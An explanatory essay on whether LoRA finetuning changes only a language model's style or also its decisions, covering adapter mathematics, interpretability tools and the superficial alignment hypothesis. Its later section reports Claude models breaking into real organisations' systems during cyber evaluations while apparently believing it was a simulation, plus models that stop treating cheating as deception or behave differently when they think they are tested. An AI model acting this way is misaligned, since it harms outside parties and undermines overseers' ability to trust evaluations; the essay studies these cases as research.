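# Does LoRA finetuning change only a language model's style, or also how it decides?

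## What a LoRA adapter changes, and what counts as more than style

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) finetunes a large language model using relatively few computing resources. Finetuning is further training on a fairly small set of chosen examples. It follows pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. LoRA leaves the original weights (the numbers that pretraining produced) unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Companies use adapters to give a general model a house tone or a speciality, and safety researchers use them to build models with a known flaw to study.

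Researchers disagree about how much a LoRA adapter changes a model. Some think it mostly changes how the model sounds, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and later training mainly selects a format. Others think it can change what the model treats as true and how it chooses. A third group expects the model to keep the same knowledge but use it differently. An experiment can support one of these views only if it is clear how an adapter changes the model's computations and what a change in how the model decides would look like in its answers and activations.

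### The addition to the weights

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Several dozen layers update these numbers in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying a vector of activations x by a matrix of weights W. Full finetuning can change every entry of every such matrix.

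Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, confined the change to the product of two thin matrices. For each matrix that gets an adapter, the formula is

W' = W + (α/r)BA

LoRA in effect replaces a model's original weight matrix W with W' = W + (α/r)BA. W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The rank r is the number of independent directions the adapter can use in this matrix. The constant α, which the experimenter fixes before training, sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only A and B. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model begins as an exact copy of the original. After training, one can permanently add (α/r)BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as it did before finetuning.

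A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B each hold 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% of the full matrix. This share grows in proportion to the rank. The share for a whole model can be lower, because many adapters leave some matrices unchanged. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) adapted only the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion weights, and trained 0.048% of the total at rank 4 and 0.387% at rank 32. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines that compared LoRA with full finetuning, reports that a rank-one adapter on every weight matrix of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million numbers.

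An adapter's rank alone does not show how strongly it affects the model, because its update is also multiplied by α/r, a factor that is easy to overlook when comparing experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes one set-up with rank 1 and α = 256 and another with rank 32 and α = 64. The multipliers are 256 and 2, so the rank-1 adapter's is 128 times as large. The finished adapters' updates may not differ by the same ratio, because their size also depends on the trained values of A and B. Hu and colleagues also point out that, with the usual optimiser, changing α acts much like changing the learning rate. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that some implementations divide α by √r instead of r.

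### Why a low-rank change need not be a small one

The rank r of a LoRA update BA limits the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output, but not the size of the change in each direction. BA is a sum of r products, each a column of B times a row of A. Multiplying a row of A by the input x gives a single number, which scales the matching column of B, and the scaled column is added to the output.

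Hu and colleagues compared the size of a LoRA update with the size of the original weights in one layer of OpenAI's 175-billion-weight GPT-3. They measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The original query matrix (one of the attention matrices) had size 61.95, and the rank-4 update had size 6.91, about a ninth as large. But within the few directions in which the update acted, the original matrix had size only 0.32, so the update was about 21.5 times as large there. The exact ratio may not generalize because it comes from a single layer, but the measurement shows that an update can be small relative to the whole matrix and still be much larger than the original weights in the directions where it acts.

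Behaviour can shift a good deal as well. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-one adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable numbers as the model has weights. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 23% to 50%, where full finetuning reached 60%. Over three benchmarks the adapter recovered between 73% and 90% of the gain from full finetuning. (Whether training had created that ability or only called it up is another matter, and Ward and colleagues themselves speak of eliciting it.)

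The adapter's effect also varies with the input. For an input x it adds (α/r)BAx, which is large for some inputs and near zero for others. The result then passes through all the later layers, which include nonlinear steps. An MLP unit, for example, may output almost nothing until its input passes some level, so a small change can have no effect at one position and activate the unit at another. Attention responds in a similarly uneven way. The expression (α/r)BAx therefore describes the adapter's effect exactly only at the output of the matrix it modifies. In later layers, the difference between the finetuned and the original model also depends on all the computation in between.

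Prasanth K measured that difference in the residual stream and found that its average size grew about eighteenfold for the rank-4 adapter, from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. All 42 layers had adapters, each making its own addition, and activations in such models tend to grow with depth anyway, so the growth isn't purely the amplification of an early change. The rank-32 adapter had eight times as many parameters but produced a difference of nearly the same size, 331, so the size of an adapter's effect on the residual stream can't be estimated from its parameter count.

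### A rank-one adapter, worked through

At rank one, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. The adapter adds α(a·x)b, where the dot product a·x measures how strongly the input x points along a. So a works as a detector, and b is the direction the adapter writes into the activations when the detector fires.

Suppose someone offers a model a choice between a sure 50 euros and a coin toss that pays 120 euros or nothing. The log-odds for the toss are the logarithm of the probability of choosing the toss divided by the probability of choosing the sure 50 euros. If the original model's log-odds are −1, it chooses the toss with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. Let a match a pattern in the activations that appears when a prompt offers a gamble for money, so that α(a·x) is 1 on such prompts and 0 on all others. Suppose also that the later layers turn b into 2 extra units of log-odds for the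 toss. The new log-odds are −1 + 2 = 1, and the probability of the toss rises to 0.73. If the prompt asks for a translation or a recipe, α(a·x) is 0 and the model computes exactly what it computed before.

The reply may change only from "I would take option A" to "I would take option B", so a comparison of tone, length or politeness would miss the difference. If the software always outputs the more probable answer, the model goes from never taking this toss to always taking it. If the software samples, the model goes from taking the toss in roughly one reply in four to three in four.

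The same 2-unit increase in log-odds can also have little effect on the probability. For a plainly terrible gamble, it might raise the log-odds from −6 to −4, which raises the probability of choosing the gamble from 0.2% to 1.8%. The adapter's effect would therefore look negligible in an evaluation made up of lopsided gambles and dramatic in one made up of close calls.

In real adapters, a·x is rarely exactly zero, because a dot product has no threshold, and when it is negative the adapter adds its write vector with the sign reversed. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes adapters that respond to a trigger in the text and come close to the ideal case. Each has one read vector of 5,120 numbers and one write vector of 17,408, attached to a single MLP matrix. Even in these adapters, the MLP's gate, which also depends on the input,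 scales each entry of the written vector before it reaches the residual stream.

Above rank one, dividing an adapter into separate detectors is partly arbitrary. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible r by r matrix M. The two versions give the same outputs on every input, but the rows of MA are different detectors from the rows of A, and the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set. At rank one, only the scale and sign are arbitrary. However, a single pair must then carry everything that training put into that matrix, so it may well respond to several unrelated things. When Ward and colleagues had a language model label what activated each of their rank-one directions, it rated only 22% of them as having one clean meaning.

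The risky choice has a real counterpart. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues finetuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse economic decisions that never described the policy behind them. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated this on Google's Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 adapters. They examined the vectors that an adapter in a single layer added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. These vectors were almost all parallel, so the adapter in effect used one direction, although its rank allowed 64.

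So this adapter was not selective like the one in the worked example, at least in direction, because its output lay along the same line for text about a sea battle as for text about a gamble. Wang and colleagues then trained a single fixed vector in place of the adapter. The vector did at least as well on their test of whether the model would afterwards identify itself as risky or safe.

A fixed addition can produce conditional behaviour, as another of their tasks shows. They trained a model to choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option when it did not. Adding the same vector at the last token in both cases gave close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The frozen part of the model supplied the condition. They tentatively explain that the vector changes what attention at the last token responds to, and only prompts with the trigger contain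 a match.

### Four levels of change

"More than style" can mean several things, and the coin toss helps to separate them.

Surface style is wording, tone and format. After finetuning, a model might answer in one blunt line instead of three courteous paragraphs and still choose a sure 50 euros over a gamble. To show that only style changed, researchers can score the choice separately from the text, for instance by measuring the log-odds of the two option letters over a large set of gambles. If the log-odds stay the same while the text changes, the change is one of style. Scoring the choice separately also matters because a model can start to talk like a gambler but keep picking the safe option.

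A representation is the pattern of activations that carries a piece of information, here perhaps how much the outcomes of an option vary. Finetuning could blur that information, so that the model represents the toss and the sure sum alike, or distort it, so that the model represents the toss as paying more than it does. Suppose that before finetuning, a classifier could tell risky from safe options using the activations at the positions where the prompt describes them. If it fails after finetuning, the information may only have moved to another direction, but if a newly trained classifier fails too, the information is gone or harder to extract. Stronger evidence would be that copying the finetuned model's activations at those positions into the original model makes the original model choose as the finetuned one does.

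The readout is the computation that turns represented information into an answer. When only the readout changes, the activations at the description of the toss carry the same information as before, but the model weights it differently. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which studies post-training in general and not only LoRA, uses an idea from psychology in which a judgement passes through two lenses in series. The first encodes the text, and the second turns that encoding into an answer. The two are partly separable because the model answers at the last position, so information about the options has to reach that position through attention, either directly or by way of the question. A readout change should therefore alter the choices without reducing the classifier's accuracy at the description, and it should transfer between models when one swaps the activations at the positions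 after the description. Laubrock's swaps showed this separation from about the middle layers onward, but in lower layers the activations of the text itself also contributed in some of the models.

The worked example could belong to either of these two levels. If b pushes along a direction that later layers use for "take the toss", the readout has changed. If b makes the model represent the toss as less risky, and later layers use that estimate as they did before, the representation has changed. The probability is 0.73 in both cases, so offering the model this gamble repeatedly would not show which one changed. Other questions might help, such as how risky the toss is, if the model's answer draws on the same activations.

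The policy is the whole mapping from situations to choices, so a single flipped answer is weak evidence about it. Testing for a change in policy requires many gambles that were not in training, with different stakes, odds and phrasings, and with the options in both orders. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits utility models, formulas that economists use to summarise attitudes to risk, to the choices that language models make. A simple one values a sum of x euros at x to the power ρ. At ρ = 1, a coin toss for 120 euros is worth 60 and a sure 50 euros is worth 50, so the model should take the toss. At any ρ below about 0.79, it should take the sure sum. If finetuning moves ρ from 0.5 to 1, the formula predicts different choices across whole families of gambles that the model never saw in training. If the model had only learned to name option B, no value of ρ would fit its choices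 well once the options were swapped. The paper reports that post-training on multiple-choice questions about financial and operational risks did shift the fitted preferences of several models.

We observe policy in the model's behaviour, while the other levels, representation and readout, are places inside the model where the cause of a change may lie. A change of style must also have an internal cause, so finding one doesn't show that more than style has changed. A change counts as more than style if the model's choices change even when we hold the wording fixed or set it aside.

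### The instruments

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Given activation vectors h with labels ("risky option", "safe option"), one fits a vector w and a constant c so that the sign of w·h + c predicts the label, then tests the probe on held-out examples. If it predicts well, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. This is only a correlation, because the model may never use that information.

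Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs and observing how its behaviour changes. It can show that a push along that direction causes the answer to change, but not that the model relies on the direction when it isn't steered. The size of the push also matters. When Ward and colleagues tried steering with the directions from their adapter, they needed more than 50 times the normal activation size to see an effect, and at that size the model kept interrupting its reasoning with the word "Wait". They called the result inconclusive.

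Activation patching replaces some internal states of one run with those from another run or another model. If the answer changes to match the transplanted states, then those states cause the answer, at least in that context. Wang and colleagues used it on their trigger task. They gave the steered model the original model's attention queries at the last token (the vectors that determine which tokens the model attends to), and the trigger lost its effect when they did this in all layers. Ablation follows the same logic but removes a component instead of replacing it. It suits LoRA well because parts of an adapter are easy to switch off. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) used ablation on an adapter for a text-based game. With the full adapter, the model won 90% of 60 games and followed a particular rule of play in 90%. With only the adapter's MLP part, it won 92% and followed the rule in 92%. With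 only the attention part, it still won 77% but followed the rule in just 7%. Sixty games is a small sample, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be noise, and it ties the rule-following, which is a feature of policy, to the MLP part of the adapter.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the activations as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training penalises the error between h and ĥ and the total size of z, so most entries of z end up at zero. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary direction, or feature. Prasanth K used dictionaries with 16,384 features for activations of 3,584 numbers. Researchers, or often a language model, name each feature based on the texts on which it is most active.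 These names reflect only correlations until someone steers with the feature or removes it and sees the expected effect.

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after finetuning, using its weights, its activations on the same text, or dictionaries fitted to both models at once. LoRA makes the first step easy because the difference in weights is the adapter, which researchers can turn off. But a difference they find may not be the cause of a behaviour. *From LoRA to Language* translated the main directions of its adapters into vocabulary and found that, for every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked at the top in some layer, direction and sign, so a match was weak evidence of what an adapter had learned. Researchers can test whether a difference is causal by transplanting the differing states from one model into the other. Results from LoRA also may not carry over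 to full finetuning, because *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure.

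## The view that finetuning mainly selects style and format

When a user asks a question, a model that has only been pretrained may repeat it or add more questions of the same kind, as in a list of exercises. A short round of finetuning usually fixes this, and the model can then correctly answer many questions on topics the finetuning examples never covered. The simplest explanation is that pretraining supplied the knowledge, and finetuning only taught the model which kind of text to produce.

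Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this explanation into the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, alignment (here, the later training that makes a model an assistant) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The hypothesis is about finetuning in general, but it also applies to LoRA because full finetuning can make any weight change that an adapter can. If full finetuning only selects a format, an adapter should do no more.

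### A thousand examples

If finetuning only teaches a format, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this by finetuning Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMa model on 1,000 prompts with careful answers, three quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the one from OpenAI's GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and at least as good as the one from the older DaVinci003 in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMa model finetuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test on a smaller model, using up to sixteen times as much data did not improve the helpfulness scores that ChatGPT assigned.

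Zhou and colleagues' result on conversation is perhaps the most persuasive. None of LIMA's 1,000 finetuning examples was a dialogue, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. When they added 30 dialogues and repeated the finetuning, the new model failed in 1 of 46 turns. Ten conversations are a small test, but 30 dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, so the model must already have had most of that ability.

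The preference ratings are weaker evidence, because a judge can prefer a wrong answer that reads well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, finetuned one copy of Meta's Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy on 84.4% of the problems and the maths copy on 0.24%.

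### Which words change

A more direct test is to check where a finetuned model and its original predict different tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the finetuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the original model the same question and answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the finetuned model's choice. Across 1,000 prompts with Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the original ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

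The two models disagreed mostly on words such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot", and tended to agree on words that carried facts. The disagreement was largest at the start of an answer and shrank as the answer went on, as one would expect if finetuning mainly starts the model in the right register.

If finetuning mainly selects style and format, a good prompt should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three sample answers in an assistant's style, and gave it to models that had no finetuning. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. With this prompt, the original Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its finetuned version, and Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 against 4.67. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower than its finetuned version,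 at 4.33 against 4.47. Lin and colleagues add that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need finetuning.

This is good evidence that the facts in a chatbot's answers come from pretraining. It is much weaker evidence that finetuning doesn't change decisions, because Lin and colleagues count refusal words as stylistic, and the choice between "Here" and "Sorry" determines whether the user gets any help. The method also makes such a decision look small, because once the answer begins "I'm sorry, but I", the original model will probably continue the refusal too. A long refusal may therefore differ from the original's preferred tokens at only one or two positions.

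The measure can miss a reversed decision, as in the coin toss example from the previous section. If finetuning raises the probability of the toss from 0.27 to 0.73, the finetuned model picks the toss, which was the original model's second choice, so the token counts towards the 92.2% in the top three. A model could reverse its choice on every two-option question without any shift outside the top three.

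Prompts can change what a model decides as well as its style, so a change that a prompt can reproduce isn't necessarily stylistic. On requests designed to elicit harmful answers, Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety with a bare template. With a longer version of the prompt, containing eight examples, it scored 4.97, almost the same as the chat version's 5.00. The model went from mostly complying to mostly declining or redirecting, which is a change of policy.

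Later work gives the view some further support. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the activations of original and finetuned models layer by layer. In a 32-billion-weight model, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical structure stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 by the last layer. If finetuning mostly affects wording, one would expect changes to be concentrated near the output like this. But when they trained LoRA adapters for GSM8K, adapting only the middle layers gave 37.5% accuracy, against 28% for adapting all layers, and adapting only the top fifth did worse. So, at least for maths, the layers that differ most after finetuning are not the ones where an adapter helps most.

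Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, make a narrower case, about supervised finetuning (training on example answers) as preparation for reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. They finetuned a one-billion-weight model on eight incorrect three-line sums before reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The model reached 69.30%, against 60.71% when the preparation used full correct solutions and 35.00% with no preparation. The incorrect sums could teach only a layout, and learning it evidently helped. However, eight correct sums led to only 60.93%, and there is no obvious reason why incorrect sums should work better than correct ones, so some of these gaps are probably noise. The same experiments also provide evidence against the broader view, because supervised finetuning on flawed solutions made the models reason worse. Before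 reinforcement learning repaired the damage, average accuracy fell from 43.61% to 13.80% as the share of flawed examples rose to 100%.

### Measuring superficiality in bits

Supporters of the hypothesis have used "superficial" to mean that finetuning needs few examples, that it changes few weights, or that a prompt can replace it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure all three by the length of a computer program.

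They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over inputs drawn with those probabilities. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Conditional task complexity is the same quantity when the program can also read a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length:

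C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would presumably be enormous, because it would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic. With access to a good language model, the program might need little more than a prompt. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that for many complex tasks, a short program with access to a pretrained model can score highly.

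No general procedure can find the shortest program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built programs in three ways and took the best lengths as upper bounds:

- The inference-control route stores a compressed prompt and places it before each question.
- The data route stores compressed training examples. When the program runs, it finetunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- The parameter route stores the weights of a trained LoRA adapter.

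The model itself compresses the text. A token to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10. Examples that the model predicts well therefore take few bits to store. Adapter weights normally take 16 bits each. The count includes the script but not standard Python libraries.

Some of the resulting programs are very small compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Some of the original failures were probably failures to give an answer in the expected form, as the hypothesis would predict. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits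 raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

Among the best programs, those that used prompts were the shortest, those that stored examples were longer, and those that used LoRA adapters were the longest. But an adapter's file size can overstate how much information it adds to the model. The rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B from the previous section has about 3 million numbers, or 6 megabytes at 16 bits each, which is about forty times the size of the 151-kilobyte program. Anyone with the original model, the training examples, the code and the random seed could in principle train the same adapter again. If the examples, code and seed compress to 200 kilobytes, the adapter adds at most 200 kilobytes of information.

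Before post-training (all the training stages after pretraining), Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and SmolLM3, a three-billion-weight model, needed one of 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either model's score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training lets a much shorter program reach it.

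That is a precise version of the idea that post-training brings out what is already there. But both models' post-training data included material for GSM8K and for their instruction-following test, and SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens. The programs measured afterwards are short partly because their length no longer includes the information added to the weights by post-training, so it doesn't show that post-training itself added little. The best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. All the lengths are upper bounds, so a better short program might have got more out of the pretrained model, or there might have been nothing more to get.

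### When more data keeps helping

Critics of the hypothesis point out that finetuning keeps improving a model long after it has learned the format. Raghavendra and colleagues finetuned several Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, for maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples, so each doubling multiplied it by about the same factor. They also had GPT-4o classify the Llama-3 models' mistakes on maths and multi-step questions. Formatting mistakes mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes continued to fall.

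Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether finetuning can add facts, using 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. Finetuning on the events raised accuracy on two-step questions about them from 12% to 37%. A copy that had first practised multi-step questions rose from 27% to 55%. They infer that the practice helped the model absorb new knowledge, but the gains were similar, at 25 points without practice and 28 with it, and the test had only 100 questions. Even the unpractised model could use some of the new facts in questions it had not trained on, which contradicts a strict reading of the hypothesis, in which all knowledge comes from pretraining.

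According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes a similar objection, that the hypothesis implies performance should level off quickly, when it often doesn't. They reply that the required performance δ is part of the definition, so a task can need little information at one level of performance and much more at a higher one. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with 151 kilobytes, and much larger programs barely improved on that, so reaching the highest performance might take far more information. On this view, early gains from a few examples and slow gains from thousands more are parts of the same curve.

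I think this answer resolves most of the disagreement about data, but it weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to decide how short a program or how high a score is needed to count as superficial. The claim is also only about "many" tasks, so a few that require long programs can't refute it. And the definition no longer mentions format. Zhou and colleagues claimed both that capabilities come from pretraining and that later training teaches a format, and program length bears directly only on the first claim.

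### A small change can be a change of policy

Finetuning could change more than style even if it adds little information. Suppose a model chooses between a cautious option and a bold one in each of 1,000 gambles. If its choices follow no pattern, specifying them takes 1,000 bits. But suppose the model can already work out what a cautious person and a bold person would choose, and a single internal setting determines which of the two it follows. Changing that setting takes one bit, plus a little fixed code, and reverses all 1,000 choices, while the tone of the replies could stay the same.

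Conversely, finetuning can add a lot of information to a model without changing how it decides. A random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so teaching a model 4,000 of them takes about 133,000 bits, some thirty times the length of the program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Afterwards the model could still make all the same choices about money as before. Description length measures how much one has to add to a particular model to get a result, not how many decisions the addition changes or how much those decisions matter.

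Wang and colleagues replaced the risk-seeking adapter with a single fixed vector, so this adapter comes close to the one-bit case. The vector takes more than one bit to store, but it is tiny compared with the model.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that in all these cases finetuning still only selects something the model already had. That seems right, and low description length supports it. A string of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b alternatives, so training that adds 5 bits can pick one of at most 32 behaviours. It can't install an arbitrary policy with thousands of unrelated exceptions, so most of the structure of the new behaviour must come from the original model. But finetuning can select more than a style. Pretraining on human writing gives a model material for imitating cautious, reckless, honest and deceitful people, as well as formal and chatty ones. Selecting among these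 can change what the model does for its users.

### Why tone is easier to teach than facts

Practitioners often advise using finetuning for tone but not for facts, and their experience may seem to support the style view. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) found the same contrast when they finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with LoRA. They trained models to answer in ten tones, such as sarcastic, formal and melancholic. Another model matched 96.3% of the answers to the correct tone, compared with an average of 10% for guessing. Models trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about events from 2024 scored 11% on questions about facts in those articles.

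These two tests differ in much more than style and content. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone amounts to about 5 bits, while the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained and tested on conversations, whereas the fact models were trained on articles and tested on exam questions. To separate these factors, the researchers trained nearly 700 more models, varying the number and kind of facts, the form of the training text and the test, and whether the facts were about the outside world or a persona for the model to adopt.

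Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion. Numbers were harder to teach than categories. Question-and-answer examples worked much better than articles, even when the test was to fill in a gap in an article. Models were also poor at using newly trained facts as steps in longer reasoning. With these factors controlled, facts about a persona were not noticeably easier to teach than facts about real or invented things. This comparison is less clean than the others because the persona models always trained on role-played conversations, but it gives no sign of a barrier between learning a manner and learning a fact.

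Zhao and colleagues also describe a series of small steps from one to the other. A model can learn to write in British English, then to write as a British person would, then to act as an athlete playing for England, and then to act as if England had won the World Cup. The first of these is a matter of style and the last is a claim about the world, with no obvious place between them where finetuning should stop working. A general preference for risk is probably nearer to a tone than to an encyclopedia in the amount of information it needs. If quantity and training format are what make finetuning easy or hard, a light adapter should be able to teach such a preference about as readily as it teaches sarcasm. (Whether low rank sets a limit of its own is a separate question.)

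## The view that finetuning changes beliefs and general dispositions

If finetuning can lead a model to act as if England had won the World Cup, it may also unintentionally change what a model treats as true. Some researchers suspect that training a model to finish tasks also teaches it any assumptions that make the tasks easier to finish. Others have found that training a model on one narrow kind of choice can give it a general tendency that appears in situations unlike any of the training examples.

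### Beliefs that make success possible

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on this error, because the models mostly seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise.

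Tim Hua, who works on behavioural evaluations at the research organisation Transluce, objected in forum comments that such a false belief can itself be a form of misalignment. He thinks current models often adopt beliefs that allow them to do whatever looks like succeeding at the task, so their errors are biased in that direction. One of the models scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's website. Hua argues that a model with sound judgement would have realised much earlier that this wasn't what the test's designers intended, though he adds that it is hard to be sure without the transcripts.

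Hua suspects that post-training strengthens this tendency and can also make models treat bad behaviour as acceptable. He cites research from the safety organisation FAR, by Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, in which a model rewarded for cheating during training stopped representing the cheating as deception. He also mentions a model he and his colleagues trained, whose coding habits depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. He is writing about post-training in general and doesn't discuss whether a LoRA adapter would be enough to have these effects.

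A biased belief could change a model's decision without changing its goals. Suppose a model is 90% sure that it is in a simulation, so the odds are 9 to 1. It then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds should become 9 to 20, which makes the probability of a simulation 31%. If the model treats the evidence as only twice as likely on the real internet, the odds become 9 to 2 and the probability is still 82%. A model that attacks only when a simulation is more likely than not would stop at 31% and continue at 82%.

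However, a more reckless model could weigh the evidence correctly and still attack at 31%. Its actions would look the same as those of a model whose beliefs had changed, so we can't tell from them whether training has changed what the model believes or how much risk of harm it accepts.

Hua concedes that researchers cannot yet reliably determine what a model believes at a given point, or even say what it means for a language model to believe something. A model's written reasoning can also leave out things that affect its actions. He therefore suggests inserting a contrary thought into the model's reasoning, such as "Wait, this looks like the real world", to see whether the attack stops. Researchers could also steer the model's activations to make it treat the situation as real use. To find out whether post-training is responsible, they could give a partly finished attack to copies of the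 model saved at earlier points in training and see whether later copies continue it more often.

A reply in the forum thread *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* suggests that belief may not be the most useful concept here. According to the reply, deciding that everything is a simulation lets a model satisfy both the pressure to produce reasoning that looks aligned and the pressure to complete the task.

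In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with edited evidence. In the most serious case, evidence that made a simulation less plausible led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. This looks more like a high tolerance for risk than an honest mistake. But separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, which supports Hua's idea that the reasoning was biased. His suspicion about the cause of the bias has weaker support, because Anthropic did not find that biased reasoning became more common during reinforcement learning.

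### Models that describe their own choices

Dispositions are easier to study in models that researchers have finetuned themselves, because the researchers know exactly what the training examples contained. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on risky or cautious choices, then asked them to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model, asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, answers "Risk-seeking".

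A very small adapter can produce this result. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) finetuned Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on risky choices, using a rank-one adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer. Their questions to the model included whether it preferred risk or safety and how it would rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. All of its answers on the test set counted as correct descriptions of the trained behaviour, as they did with a much larger adapter that covered every layer. When they trained a Qwen coding model to write insecure code, 85% of its answers described this behaviour correctly with a rank-one adapter, against 82% with the larger adapter. The rank-one figures are for the best layer in each task, so an arbitrary layer might do worse.

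If one copy of a model is trained on risky choices and another on safe choices, with the same questions and answer format, both learn the same style. Style therefore can't explain why one copy then calls itself bold and the other cautious, and the training examples contain no such descriptions to copy. The two sets of examples differ in the pattern of choices, so each copy must have learned something about its pattern that also affects its answers to other kinds of question.

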